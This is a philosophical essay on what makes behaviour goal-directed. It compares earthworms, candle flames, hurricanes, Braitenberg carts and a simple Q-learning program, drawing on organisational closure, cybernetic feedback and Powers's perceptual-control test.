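Evolutionary biologists also talk as if organisms were rational agents. When they say that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold, they mean that the behaviour evolved as a way to escape the cold. They could likewise say that the earthworm wants to stay moist. Okasha considers this talk metaphorical but useful, because it draws attention to something real. A trait has a function, whereas a whole organism has a goal, and we can speak of that goal only if the organism's traits mostly work toward the same end.

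The tests of self-generation and selection history sometimes give different answers. When a parasite, the lancet liver fluke, infects an ant, the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant powers the climb with its own muscles and fuel, but past climbs of this kind benefited flukes. The action is therefore the ant's by the first test, but its goal is the parasite's by the second.

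## Candle flames and storms that keep themselves going

A candle flame lasts only as long as it keeps melting wax and drawing in air. Its existence depends on its own activity, which is what Binswanger means by conditionality, yet a flame is not alive. If self-maintenance alone distinguished the worm from the ice cube, we would have to class the flame with the worm.

### What keeps a flame and a hurricane going

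The heat of the flame melts the wax at the top of the candle. The liquid climbs the wick, much as water climbs a paper towel, and the flame vaporises and burns it. The hot gas rises and carries off carbon dioxide and steam, while fresh air flows in below and brings oxygen. A household candle burns about a tenth of a gram of wax a minute, and each gram releases roughly 42 kilojoules, so the flame gives off about 70 watts. Melting and vaporising more wax takes only a few per cent of that. When astronauts burned candles in orbit, where hot gas does not rise, the flames were small, round and dim, because oxygen reached them only by diffusion.

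A hurricane needs sea warmer than about 26 °C. Water takes up heat as it evaporates into the air moving over the surface. The damp air spirals inward, rises in a ring of cloud round the eye, and releases that heat when the vapour condenses. The warmed air is lighter, so the pressure beneath it falls, more air rushes in, and the faster wind evaporates more water. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel described the storm as a heat engine running between the sea, at about 300 kelvin, and the top of the storm, at about 200 kelvin. No engine working between those temperatures can turn more than one third (1 − 200/300) of its heat into motion. Over land or cold water the supply of vapour drops, and the storm usually breaks up within a few days.

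Huemer offers inanimate counterexamples to Rand, and the candle flame is particularly awkward for Binswanger's more careful theory. In that theory, past benefit can lead to present action through either the individual's own survival or inheritance, and one of these is enough. The flame meets the first condition because it is still there to melt wax only if it melted wax a second ago, much as an organism is still there to act because its earlier actions kept it alive. It doesn't meet the second. One flame can light another, but the new flame's height and brightness depend on the new candle's wick and wax, so flames don't pass on differences that selection could favor.

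He can reply that the action must also be self-generated, and that the energy is in the wax, not in the flame. The whole candle does hold its own fuel, but its existence does not depend on burning, since an unlit candle lasts for years. So neither the flame nor the candle has both conditionality and stored energy. This reply is fair, but it works less well for the hurricane, which gathers vapour from the sea and carries it for some time before the vapour condenses. Anyone who wants to exclude storms has to find a further difference.

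### Parts that produce one another

Immanuel Kant contrasted a watch with a tree in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch does not replace its missing parts. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, because each part exists both for the sake of the others and by means of them. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) take from Kant a distinction between physical systems, which have no goals; artefacts, whose goals come from a designer or user; and organisms, whose goal is their own continued existence.

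Kant could not easily fit natural purposes into a science of mechanical laws. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes the result as an antinomy, a conflict between two principles that both seem compelling. It says modern organisational theories escape the antinomy by recognising more than one kind of cause within the same causal network.

Mutual production alone, though, is too common to show that a system has a goal. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes produce clouds. Mossio and Bich deny that the water cycle has a goal, because its course depends on the slope of the ground, which the cycle did not make. A river does cut its own bed, but water would still circulate if it did not. They conclude that a system has a goal only if it produces some of the conditions that channel its activity.

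Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make this precise. Take a process A → B, in which A turns into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on the process over a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

- Over τ, the process runs differently under the influence of C than it would without it.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same over τ.

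A sloping plank is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it. A blood vessel is also a constraint on the oxygen it carries, because it directs the oxygen and keeps its shape while the oxygen passes. The time scale matters because vessels change over longer periods. A constraint also gives no energy or matter to the process. The heart pumps blood using energy from fuel in its cells, which the beat uses up. Montévil and Mossio distinguish this fuel from the architecture that turns its energy into a push, and count only the architecture as a constraint. The same distinction applies to the worm, whose crawl uses up ATP but leaves the two layers of muscle as they were.

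One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs to act as a constraint. The dependence is direct if, for at least one of these features, no later process contributes to producing it. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends directly on at least one other in the set, at least one other depends on it, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets.

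### A loop inside the worm

Each of the worm's cells contains ribosomes, particles that link amino acids into proteins. One of those proteins is RNA polymerase, an enzyme that links smaller units, called nucleotides, into RNA. Ribosomes are themselves built largely from RNA, so each helps to make the other:

ribosome: amino acids → RNA polymerase

RNA polymerase: nucleotides → RNA for new ribosomes

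Without a ribosome, amino acids would almost never join in the right order. An animal ribosome adds roughly five a second, so a chain of 1,500 takes about five minutes. The ribosome is unchanged at the end and lasts for days, which makes it a constraint over those five minutes. The polymerase likewise survives making a strand of RNA. Both wear out eventually, and the cell can replace either one only if the other has been working. This dependence is direct because, although later steps trim and fold the products, the ribosome has already set the order of the amino acids and the polymerase the order of the nucleotides.

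Montévil and Mossio attribute closure to the largest known network of mutually dependent constraints, which here is the whole worm. They would not call the ribosome and polymerase a closed system, because the pair also needs DNA to copy from, a membrane to keep them together and enzymes to supply energy. The worm's network includes the nerves and muscles it crawls with. These channel the energy of food into movement, which takes the worm to damp ground. Damp ground keeps its skin moist enough to let in oxygen, which the cells use to maintain the nerves and muscles.

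The candle has constraints too, but the flame did not make most of them. The wick channels liquid wax and hardly changes while a drop climbs it, so it meets both conditions for being a constraint. But a manufacturer made the wick, and the flame slowly destroys it. The flame produces the updraught, which keeps its shape while the gas in it changes. If the updraught is a constraint, the flame has one constraint that sustains itself, whereas the worm has many that sustain one another.

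Organisational theorists have changed their minds about how to describe this. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) held that flames and hurricanes have closure, and that we can properly explain the burning partly by its effects. They denied only that a flame's components have functions, since all of them contribute to one undivided pattern, while a cell's membrane and its DNA do different jobs. Mossio and Bich deny closure to flames and allow them at most a minimal goal. They also report that some physicists would reject even that, because these physicists think outside conditions fix the whole pattern and the pattern does nothing to maintain itself. Mossio and Bich leave the dispute open, but accept that if a flame constrains itself, it has an intrinsic goal.

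### Whether closure comes in degrees

Montévil and Mossio say that whether a system has closure is a "yes or no" question. The candle makes this hard to accept. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle, published in 1861, that the updraught cools the outside of the wax, so the rim stays solid while the middle melts. This forms a cup that holds the liquid. The cup outlasts any drop that passes through it and steadies the flame's supply of fuel, and the flame drives the updraught. The cup and the updraught are therefore two different structures that help to maintain each other.

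A defender could say that the cup is dispensable, since flames burn on matches and gas jets without one, whereas no cell can live for long without ribosomes. That is true, but the definition does not require every constraint to be indispensable, and a worm can survive losing several tail segments. The defender could also refuse to count the cup or the updraught as a constraint. But then the answer depends on how finely someone describes the candle, and the theory was meant to be based on a difference in the things themselves.

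It would be better to give up the sharp line between flames and cells. A candle flame shapes existing wax and air into a cup and an updraught, while a cell makes thousands of kinds of constraint, including the machinery that builds the others. That difference is enormous, even if it is one of degree. But without a sharp line, "closure" cannot by itself settle borderline cases.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon describes a hypothetical borderline case he calls an autogen. It joins two kinds of chemistry that occur separately in nature. One is mutual catalysis, in which a molecule F speeds up production of G while G speeds up production of F. The other is self-assembly, in which molecules of one kind fit together into a shell, as proteins do around a virus. Neither lasts long alone, because the catalysts drift apart and the growing shell uses up the molecules near it. In an autogen, the catalytic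 reaction also produces the shell molecules as a by-product, so shells tend to form where the catalysts are concentrated and to close around them.

Once the shell has closed, no raw material gets in and the reaction stops. If a knock breaks the shell open where there is fresh material, the catalysts start again, produce more shell molecules and are enclosed again, sometimes in two shells instead of one. The catalysts produce the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts together, so this is closure among a handful of parts. Unlike a flame, which burns until its fuel is gone, the autogen stops while it still has what it needs to start again. Deacon thinks this makes it the simplest kind of thing with an end of its own, which is to preserve its arrangement.

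But a sealed autogen is also like the ice cube in the freezer, since it lasts without doing anything. It acts only after it has been damaged, and only if raw material is nearby, whereas a living cell at work has to repair itself constantly. So the autogen has closure, which the flame has little or none of, but most of the time it lacks the flame's conditionality. It also cannot move toward raw material or away from danger, and that kind of movement was the most striking thing about the worm.

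### Starting, adjusting and stopping

Closure explains how a worm stays in existence, but not what it will do. Two worms with the same closure may crawl in different directions, and a worm dormant in dry soil has closure but hardly moves. Barandiaran and Rama try to connect closure to behaviour by treating an agent's self-maintenance as its most general goal, and particular goals, such as getting a drink, as means to it or to intermediate goals. They then set three requirements for behaviour to be teleological.

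The agent must begin the action in relation to the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on the pavement was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down to pick it up. The agent must also be able to adjust while acting, by compensating for small disturbances or switching methods when something blocks the way. Finally, the action must end in a meaningful way. After success, the agent stops and turns to something else. After failure, it tries again with changes, tries a different method or gives up and pursues another goal. A washing machine stuck in its cycle does none of these. The agent need not show all these responses on any one occasion, but it must be disposed to produce them.

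A match starts a candle flame, and the flame begins no part of its burning in relation to a goal. Whether it adjusts is less clear. A flame bent by a draught straightens again, but it does so because hot gas rises, whether or not that helps it last. If we lower a jar over the candle, the flame burns until it has too little oxygen, whereas James's frog, also under a jar, explored until it found the brim. Similarly, a hurricane that stays in one place stirs up cold water and weakens itself, but it does not move on for that reason. The surrounding winds mostly carry it, over warm sea and land alike. Neither a flame nor a storm can succeed and then turn to something else, because it no longer exists once it stops.

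The worm begins to crawl when its skin warms, and corrects its course by swinging its head. When it reaches cool ground, it stops, and then burrows or feeds. It is less clear what it does after failing. If Darwin's critics are right that worms let go of a jammed leaf and grip it somewhere else, worms can change their method when one does not work. To test whether they also do this to escape heat, an experimenter could surround the warm patch with a barrier that a worm can pass only by burrowing.

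Barandiaran and Rama also expect giving up to have a lasting effect, such as frustration or relief, that changes what the agent does next, and they place every goal within a web of habits that makes up the agent's identity. The evidence about earthworms does not establish either feature. But their account does not require the worm to have an internal representation of cool ground, since a set of dispositions is enough. The worm could therefore have a goal on their account even if it lacks one on Okasha's suggestion.

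### Whether the end does any work

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, object to this way of explaining goals. In their example, Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If constraints on the activity of his brain and body are enough to produce the climb, his goal has no causal role. They count the autogen among the most developed thermodynamic accounts of how end-directedness began, but think it has the same problem. They want a measurable difference between behaviour with a goal and behaviour without one, and it must be a difference that physiology doesn't already explain. Their own proposal, which they call speculative, is that the underlying bodily activity becomes less predictable when a goal affects behaviour.

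There is already a measurable difference. Suppose someone could rewire a worm so that it crawled toward heat. For the first minute its muscles would work as well as any other worm's, but if it stayed in the heat, it would die. Physiology explains all of this, so it will not satisfy Froese and colleagues. But their demand depends on the assumption that an end must be a separate force to matter, which Binswanger and the organisational theorists both deny. It is also unclear why less predictable movement would be better evidence of a goal. A worm that twitched at random under the lamp would be less predictable than one that crawled straight out, and more likely to die there.

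Closure explains some things that selection history does not. Under Binswanger's definition, the first worm whose wiring took it out of the heat had no goal. On the organisational view it had one, because crawling helped to maintain the nerves and muscles that produced the crawling. Mossio and colleagues object more generally that if a trait's function depends only on its past, naming the function tells us nothing about what the trait contributes now. But closure does not explain how the first worm came to have wiring that helped it, or why nearly every worm has it today, so a full explanation needs both theories.

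Closure also helps explain why only some results of an action are goals, which was Huemer's question, since the trail left on the tray does nothing to maintain the worm. But closure, like Binswanger's definition, doesn't determine which of the helpful results is the goal of the crawl.

### Norms or only persistence

Mossio and colleagues claim that closure gives a system norms as well as goals, because the system must behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist. But ice must stay at or below 0 °C or it will cease to be ice, and nobody thinks that melting ice has done something wrong. They reply that the ice does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas the worm could not exist without its own activity.

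A more serious difficulty is that anything that exists must, at that moment, be meeting the conditions for its existence. If those conditions are its norms, it seems that nothing can fail to meet them until it stops existing. Barandiaran and Rama address this by looking at what the parts need from one another. The rest of the body needs the heart to pump at a rate that suits what the body is doing, so a heart that beats too slowly is failing even while the animal lives. Similarly, the worm's half-dry skin is failing as soon as it lets in less oxygen than the muscles need.

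Self-maintenance gives us a standard for success and failure that does not depend on an observer's preferences, but the standard is persistence. By that standard, the male antechinus, whose mating kills it, does very badly. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno responded to such cases in 2011 by extending the self-maintaining system across generations, so that the father's mating helps to maintain an organisation that includes his offspring. This gives mating a function, but the organisation that persists is no longer the animal that acts.

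The standard also does not imply that a thing ought to persist. A tapeworm has closure as fully as an earthworm does, and starving is a failure for it in the same sense, but a doctor can accept this and still prescribe a drug that kills the tapeworm.

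## A battery-powered cart that turns away from heat

A cart with two heat sensors, two motors and two wires can do roughly what the worm does under the lamp. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described machines like this in *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments he published in 1984. According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the idea came from his research on animal brains, where some structures looked to him like "pieces of computing machinery". To build the cart, put a sensor at each front corner and connect it to the motor that drives the wheel on the same side. Both motors follow one rule:

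wheel speed = 2 + 0.5 × sensor reading (in centimetres per second)

Suppose the lamp is to the cart's left, so that the left sensor reads 10 and the right sensor reads 6. The left wheel then runs at 7 cm/s and the right wheel at 5 cm/s. Because the left wheel covers more ground, the cart veers right, away from the lamp. If the wheels are 20 cm apart, the cart turns at (7 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.1 radians a second, or about 5.7 degrees a second, while moving forward at 6 cm/s.

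If we change only the wiring, so that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the same readings turn the cart toward the lamp at the same rate. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020), which describes software for simulating such vehicles, reports that Braitenberg expected people to call the vehicle that turns away a coward and the one with crossed wires aggressive, because it drives at the source until it hits it.

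The battery drives the wheels and the lamp only affects how fast they run, so the cart's motion is self-generated. A mousetrap's snap is also self-generated, so if the cart has a goal, that must depend at least partly on how the heat directs the battery's energy.

### Torpedoes, thermostats and error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argues that a machine can have a purpose because of the way it controls its own movement. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds, the gunner has to aim a kilometre ahead.

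Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs, regardless of what the thing is made of. Behaviour is passive if all its energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, and active if the thing itself supplies the energy. By this test the ice melts passively, while the worm and the cart are active. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation to another object or event.

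They denied that every machine is purposeful in this sense. A clock serves a purpose for its owner, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also fire at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful, because its steering depends on where the target is.

The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which the gap between a measured value and a target value drives action that shrinks the gap. In its simplest form:

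error = target − measured value

correction = *k* × error

The number *k* sets how strongly the device responds. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a car's cruise control set to 65 miles an hour. If the car is doing 70, the error is 65 − 70 = −5, and the minus sign means the device must supply less fuel. A thermostat works on the same principle, but a simple one just turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In both devices, the target is a physical setting that exists before the correction, not a future state.

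Feedback can also increase an error. Suppose a torpedo points 4 degrees to one side of its target, and each correction changes its heading by *k* times the error. The remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, the errors run 4, 2, 1, 0.5. If *k* is 2.5, they run 4, −6, 9, −13.5, as the torpedo swings further past its target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar swings in people with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, so the theory could lead to a claim about anatomy as well as a way of classifying machines.

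Their classification also includes behavior that requires prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to anticipate the path of the stone as well as that of the target. The cart predicts nothing and responds only to the heat currently reaching its sensors.

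### Whether the cart has a target

The cart has no target temperature. Its rule contains a basic speed of 2 cm/s and a multiplier of 0.5, but no value to compare a reading with. In a freezing room it still rolls at its basic speed until it hits something or its battery runs down, whereas the worm stops once it is out of the beam.

Someone could say that the cart's target is a difference of zero between the two sensors. The turning rate is 0.025 × (left reading − right reading), so the cart does stop turning when the readings match. But they match at two headings. Let *θ* be the angle between the cart's heading and the direction straight away from the lamp, and suppose that someone moves the lamp along with the cart to keep the distance between them constant. If the readings differ by 4 when the lamp is directly to one side, they differ by about 4 sin *θ* at other angles, and the heading changes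 as follows:

d*θ*/d*t* = −0.1 sin *θ*

A cart that starts side-on to the lamp is 90 degrees from facing directly away from it. The angle falls to about 40 degrees after ten seconds, 15 degrees after twenty and 6 degrees after thirty. Once the cart faces directly away, it goes straight, and if something knocks it off that heading, it turns back to it.

The readings also match when the cart points straight at the lamp. It then speeds up and drives into the lamp without turning. If it points slightly to one side of the lamp, it turns away, which at first increases the difference between the readings. A device that steered to minimize the difference would have turned to face the lamp instead. So the cart steers toward one heading, directly away from the heat, although no part of it stores that heading.

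Schöner, in *Braitenberg vehicles*, gives a similar analysis of a vehicle that drives toward a source, and calls the stable heading an attractor. The wires run only from sensors to wheels, but turning the vehicle changes what its sensors detect, so the feedback loop runs through the surroundings. Schöner allows that we can treat the difference between the sensor readings as an error, but objects that this assumes a single goal. If there are two sources far enough apart, the vehicle has two stable headings, and which source it approaches depends on where it starts. If the sources move close together, the two headings merge into one, even though nobody has reset a target inside the vehicle.

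The worm may not have a stored target either. If it steers as Staddon's maggots do, it compares readings taken at two times, while the cart compares readings taken at two places, and neither comparison involves an ideal temperature. A theory that requires a stored target might therefore exclude both the worm and the cart.

Dropping the requirement makes it hard to exclude much simpler things. A compass needle in thick oil follows the same equation as the cart, with *θ* as its angle from magnetic north and a different number in place of 0.1. Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that Arturo Rosenblueth and Wiener revised their classification in 1950 to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle as one example. If only the mathematical form of the behaviour mattered, the needle would seek north in the same sense that the cart avoids heat.

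### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff (in 1950) and later Ernest Nagel tried to define more exactly which patterns of behaviour are goal-directed. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) uses two of their criteria, persistence and plasticity. A thing is persistent if it returns to a path toward its goal after something pushes it off, and plastic if it can head for the goal from many starting points. A bacterium swimming toward food strays constantly, but on average it keeps moving toward higher concentrations, wherever it entered the food's gradient. A thrown ball does not return to its original path after a gust of wind deflects it.

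The cart is persistent and plastic unless it points almost exactly at the lamp. But so is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom if someone nudges it. So is the ice cube, if we take room temperature as its goal. In a warm room it warms toward that temperature from any colder one, and if someone puts it back in the freezer for an hour, it starts warming again when it comes out. Ernst Mayr gave the example of hot iron cooling down. He called such processes "teleomatic" because they reach their ends by following natural laws, without a program to guide them (Babcock and McShea 2023, *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*).

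Sommerhoff and Nagel had anticipated the problem, and each added a condition to exclude cases like the ball. Roughly, the disturbance and the response have to be independent, meaning that physical law alone doesn't tie one to the other. When a ball is partway up the side of a bowl, gravity and the slope fix the force that will bring it back. In the cart, a hot left sensor could have sped up either wheel or neither, depending on the wiring.

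The condition is less clear than it looks, because a compass needle's response also depends on how the needle happens to be arranged. If someone reversed its magnetism, it would point south. But the magnetic field both determines which way the needle turns and does the work of turning it, whereas the lamp's heat only gives the cart a signal and the battery does the work. We can therefore stop the cart's response by cutting a wire, even though the same heat still reaches the sensor. The cart's own energy matters because a weak signal can direct it in whichever way the wiring provides. A mousetrap also has a separate source of power, but a touch releases that power without steering it.

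### Guidance by fields

McShea and Babcock count the ball in the bowl as only slightly goal-directed. In their "field theory", a larger structure surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. A homing torpedo moves within the sound that spreads out from a ship. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from other beetles keeps to a straight line by using the Milky Way. The field is present wherever the smaller thing strays, so it can correct errors, which explains persistence. For example, a watch that receives signals from a phone corrects itself, while an old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it. The field also covers a wide area, so it can guide the thing from many starting points, which explains plasticity.

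They measure degrees of goal-directedness by counting how many levels of fields and guided parts are nested inside one another, and how many such systems run side by side. The ball has no relevant levels inside it. A bacterium has one or two, and a beetle has many, since it also finds food and mates, steers round obstacles and regulates its own chemistry.

The theory ranks the three heat-lamp cases in a plausible order. The ice cube is in the lamp's field of heat but has no internal system for responding to it, so it belongs with the ball, if the theory covers changes of temperature. The cart, much like the bacterium, has sensors and motors within the field. The worm belongs near the beetle. The theory is also right that information about direction comes from outside, since nothing inside the cart or the worm records where the lamp is.

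But the cart with crossed wires is in the same field and has the same number of levels, and it drives into the lamp. Within the same field, the wiring determines whether a cart goes toward the heat or away from it. McShea and Babcock do give internal mechanisms a role. They say that a sunflower's mechanisms turn its head while the sun provides the guidance. But knowing what guides something isn't enough to tell us its goal. The amount of nesting also doesn't seem to measure how goal-directed a behavior is. Adding a separate device to regulate the battery's temperature would make the cart more complex without making its avoidance of the lamp any more goal-directed.

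The cart's rule leaves it no choice, which some people would take as another reason to dismiss it. Babcock and McShea think the same worry lies behind much of science's distrust of teleology. Saying that a lion tries to catch a gazelle implies that it might fail, but in a deterministic world everything that happens had to happen. They answer that freedom is always freedom from something in particular. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon may obey strict laws, yet they are free to be anywhere inside it while it carries them round the room. In the same way, the cart can end up in many different places, and a jammed wheel can make it fail to escape, even if physics determines every movement. Physics governs the worm's muscles too, so the worry would not separate the cart from the worm.

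### Finding out what the cart controls

One older objection to any theory that identifies goals from behaviour is that the goal may not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch at an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send it signals, so its goal can't be a relation to a real mouse. A stored target helps in some of these cases. A cruise control set to 65 still contains that setting when a hill is too steep for the car to reach that speed. The cart contains no such setting, and in a room that is equally hot everywhere, it drives fast in a straight line. To say it is avoiding heat there is to say that it would turn toward the cooler side if there were one.

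The other objection is that one movement has many results. As the cart leaves the lamp, it also approaches the far wall, moves into shadow and drains its battery. Watching it once will not show which of these, if any, it is steering by, but experiments can tell us more. If we move the wall, the cart's path stays the same. If we replace the lamp with a light that gives off almost no heat, the cart ignores it. If we hold a match to the left sensor, the cart turns right even though the rest of it is cool.

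William T. Powers, a physicist and engineer, turned this kind of experiment into a general method. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* presents his main idea, from a book of 1973, that organisms vary what they do in order to control what they perceive. Cruise control illustrates it well. The device can't detect hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer, but it can detect speed, and it uses more or less fuel to keep the speed steady. We can therefore predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use. Powers's test for a controlled variable looks for something that stays steady in this way:

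1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how much a disturbance would change that variable if the system did nothing to oppose it.
3. Apply the disturbance and see whether the variable changes much less than that.
4. If it does, check that the system's own action is what keeps it steady, and that the control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable.

If the variable changes as much as predicted, the system is not controlling it, and the experimenter should guess again.

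A melting ice cube almost passes the test. A 10-watt lamp gives it 600 joules a minute, enough to warm 20 grams of ice by about 14 °C if none of it melted. Yet its temperature stays at 0 °C, even under a stronger lamp, because the heat goes into breaking up the crystal. We should therefore predict a steady temperature from ice that does nothing, and there is no sensor to block. Someone who knew nothing about melting might conclude that the ice was controlling its temperature, so the second step of the test is only as reliable as the physics behind the prediction.

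The cart controls its heading relative to the lamp over most of the circle. If we turn it 30 degrees away from its course, it swings back, whereas a cart with cut wires stays 30 degrees off. The cart doesn't seem to control its temperature. If we bring the lamp closer, the cart drives off and its temperature readings fall again, but they keep falling and the cart does nothing to bring them back up.

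The worm probably controls more than the cart does. Earthworms on a surface that is warm at one end and cold at the other tend to settle somewhere between, so they seem to oppose cooling as well as heating. The test could also partly settle whether the worm is escaping warmth or staying moist, a question that neither Binswanger's definition nor closure could answer. If an experimenter warmed the worm in air too damp to dry its skin and it still left, it would be controlling warmth. That would not show why worms evolved to do so, since warmth may only be a sign that they are likely to dry out.

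The worm also has more ways than the cart of reaching the condition it controls. When the cart runs into a wall, it keeps pushing until its battery is flat. It cannot reverse, and with one wheel jammed it can only go round in circles. James would have classed it nearer to the iron filings than to the frog. Unlike the filings, it corrects its course, but it cannot try another method when that fails.

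### Whose goal it is

Even if the cart steers toward a definite end, that end may belong only to whoever built it. Nahas illustrates the traditional distinction with a knife, which has a purpose because a maker or user gives it one. He argues that not all purposes can be derived in this way, since something must have purposes of its own before it can give them to a knife. Following the philosophers Hans Jonas, Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon, he thinks cybernetics left out the agent, the individual who has the goal and benefits from reaching it.

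The criticism shows that calling the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful is ambiguous. It could mean that the torpedo, unlike a gun, steers itself toward the ship, or that the goal of hitting the ship belongs to the torpedo. But a hit benefits the navy that launched the torpedo and destroys the torpedo itself. Self-steering therefore does not show that a machine has a goal of its own.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests another way to distinguish organisms from engineered devices. A human operator usually sets a device's target from outside, whereas an organism's targets come from within. A driver can set the speed of a simple cruise control, but a passenger can only ask the driver to slow down. This difference does not separate organisms from machines in general, because many cars now have a cruise control that lowers its own target speed when the car ahead slows down. And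 the liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass interferes with the ant's behaviour from inside its body, but for the fluke's benefit.

Binswanger's theory, which ties goals to survival needs, gives a firmer reason to deny that the cart has a goal. The cart needs nothing, and would last longest switched off. Heat might melt its solder, in which case turning away would protect it, but any object that heat can damage is safer away from heat. Turning away in the past also did not keep any cart running so that it could turn again. A builder might choose this wiring because it worked in earlier carts, and past successes would then help to cause the present turn. But they would do so because the builder wanted a cart that avoids heat, not because avoiding heat helped carts survive. It would be harder to deny that a machine had goals if it had to act to keep running.

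Daniel Dennett challenged the distinction in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), which is mainly about what makes an inner state mean one thing and not another. He imagines a drinks machine, built to accept American quarters, that is moved to Panama and accepts a local coin it cannot tell from a quarter. Whether it is now making mistakes depends on what people are using it for, and nothing inside the machine could determine this. His opponents would agree, but would say that living minds are different. So Dennett imagines someone who builds a robot to look after his frozen body until the twenty-fifth century. However clever the robot is, Dennett's opponents would say that its goals are derived from its builder's. Yet natural selection built our bodies, in Richard Dawkins's phrase, as survival machines for genes. Dennett argues that if having an outside source makes the robot's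 goals derived, ours are derived too, and so are the worm's.

The obvious reply is that natural selection is not a designer and has no goals to pass on. Nahas warns against treating it as a watchmaker with purposes. The reply is correct, but it also weakens the argument against machines. If a process without goals can produce a worm that has them, then goals do not have to come from something that already had them. And if goals are not passed from maker to product, the fact that a builder has a goal does not show that what he builds has none of its own. Parents may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, but the child still has goals that are not theirs.

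So Dennett is right that a goal isn't derived just because it came from outside. But he does not show that the worm and the cart are alike, because only the worm benefits from its own movement. Suppose an angler shines a lamp on a box of worms to make them crawl into his bait tin. The crawling serves his purpose, but it also keeps the worms' skin moist, and it would do so even if he had no use for them. If he uses the cart to find the coolest corner of his shed, its turning serves his purpose too. When he loses interest, the cart still steers away from the lamp just as reliably, but this no longer benefits anyone.

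We can still say that the cart avoids heat, and use this to predict where it will go. That description depends on the wiring and would be true even if a flood had assembled the cart from scrap. The builder's goal is separate and can conflict with what the cart does. If the builder wanted a cart that seeks heat but forgot to cross the wires, the cart would fail to do what the builder intended, although Powers's test would show it steering accurately away from the lamp.

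## A program trained to avoid heat

The cart turned away from the lamp because someone had connected each sensor to the wheel on its own side. A builder could instead let a program set these connections by trial and error. The program would start with no tendency to avoid heat and would acquire one from the results of its own moves.

### Learning a way round the hot square

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out *actions* and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. The situation it is in is called the *state*, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time, which can mean accepting a poor reward now for a better one later.

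Suppose the program moves a marker between adjacent squares of a small grid:

| A (start) | B (under the lamp) | C (shade) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

Entering a hot square earns −10. Entering the shade earns +10 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0. Under a common method called Q-learning, the program stores an estimate, *Q*, for each move from each square, of how much reward will follow if it makes that move. All the estimates start at zero. The program makes the move with the highest estimate, chooses at random when there is a tie, and then updates:

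new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best *Q* in the next square − old *Q*)

The 0.5 sets how fast it learns, and the 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones.

On its first run, the program happens to go right from A, into the heat. Its estimate for that move becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−10 + 0 − 0) = −5. On the second run, it compares −5 for going right with 0 for going down, and goes down. Suppose that it then happens to go through D, E and F to the shade, and that later ties fall the same way. Only the last move earns anything, so only the estimate for going up from F changes, to 5. On the third run, the move from E to F still earns nothing, but it leads to a square where the best estimate is 5, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The estimates along the route develop like this:

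| After run | A, right | A, down | D, right | E, right | F, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | −5 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

With more runs, the last four columns approach 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Going down from A has never earned a reward directly, but the program now selects that move because it has led to a reward later.

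Larger systems have too many states to list, so they replace the table with a neural network. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind used this method to train a network on Atari video games, with the screen as the state and the score as the reward. It played many of the games about as well as people do, but they had to train it separately on each one.

### Reward in place of survival

Much of this fits Binswanger's theory of goal-causation. The program goes down from A on its fifth run because of what earlier moves brought about, and every cause comes before its effect. But the rewards have no survival value for the program. It continues to exist whether it receives a reward of 10 or −10, and its estimates would stay on a disk just as long if they were all wrong.

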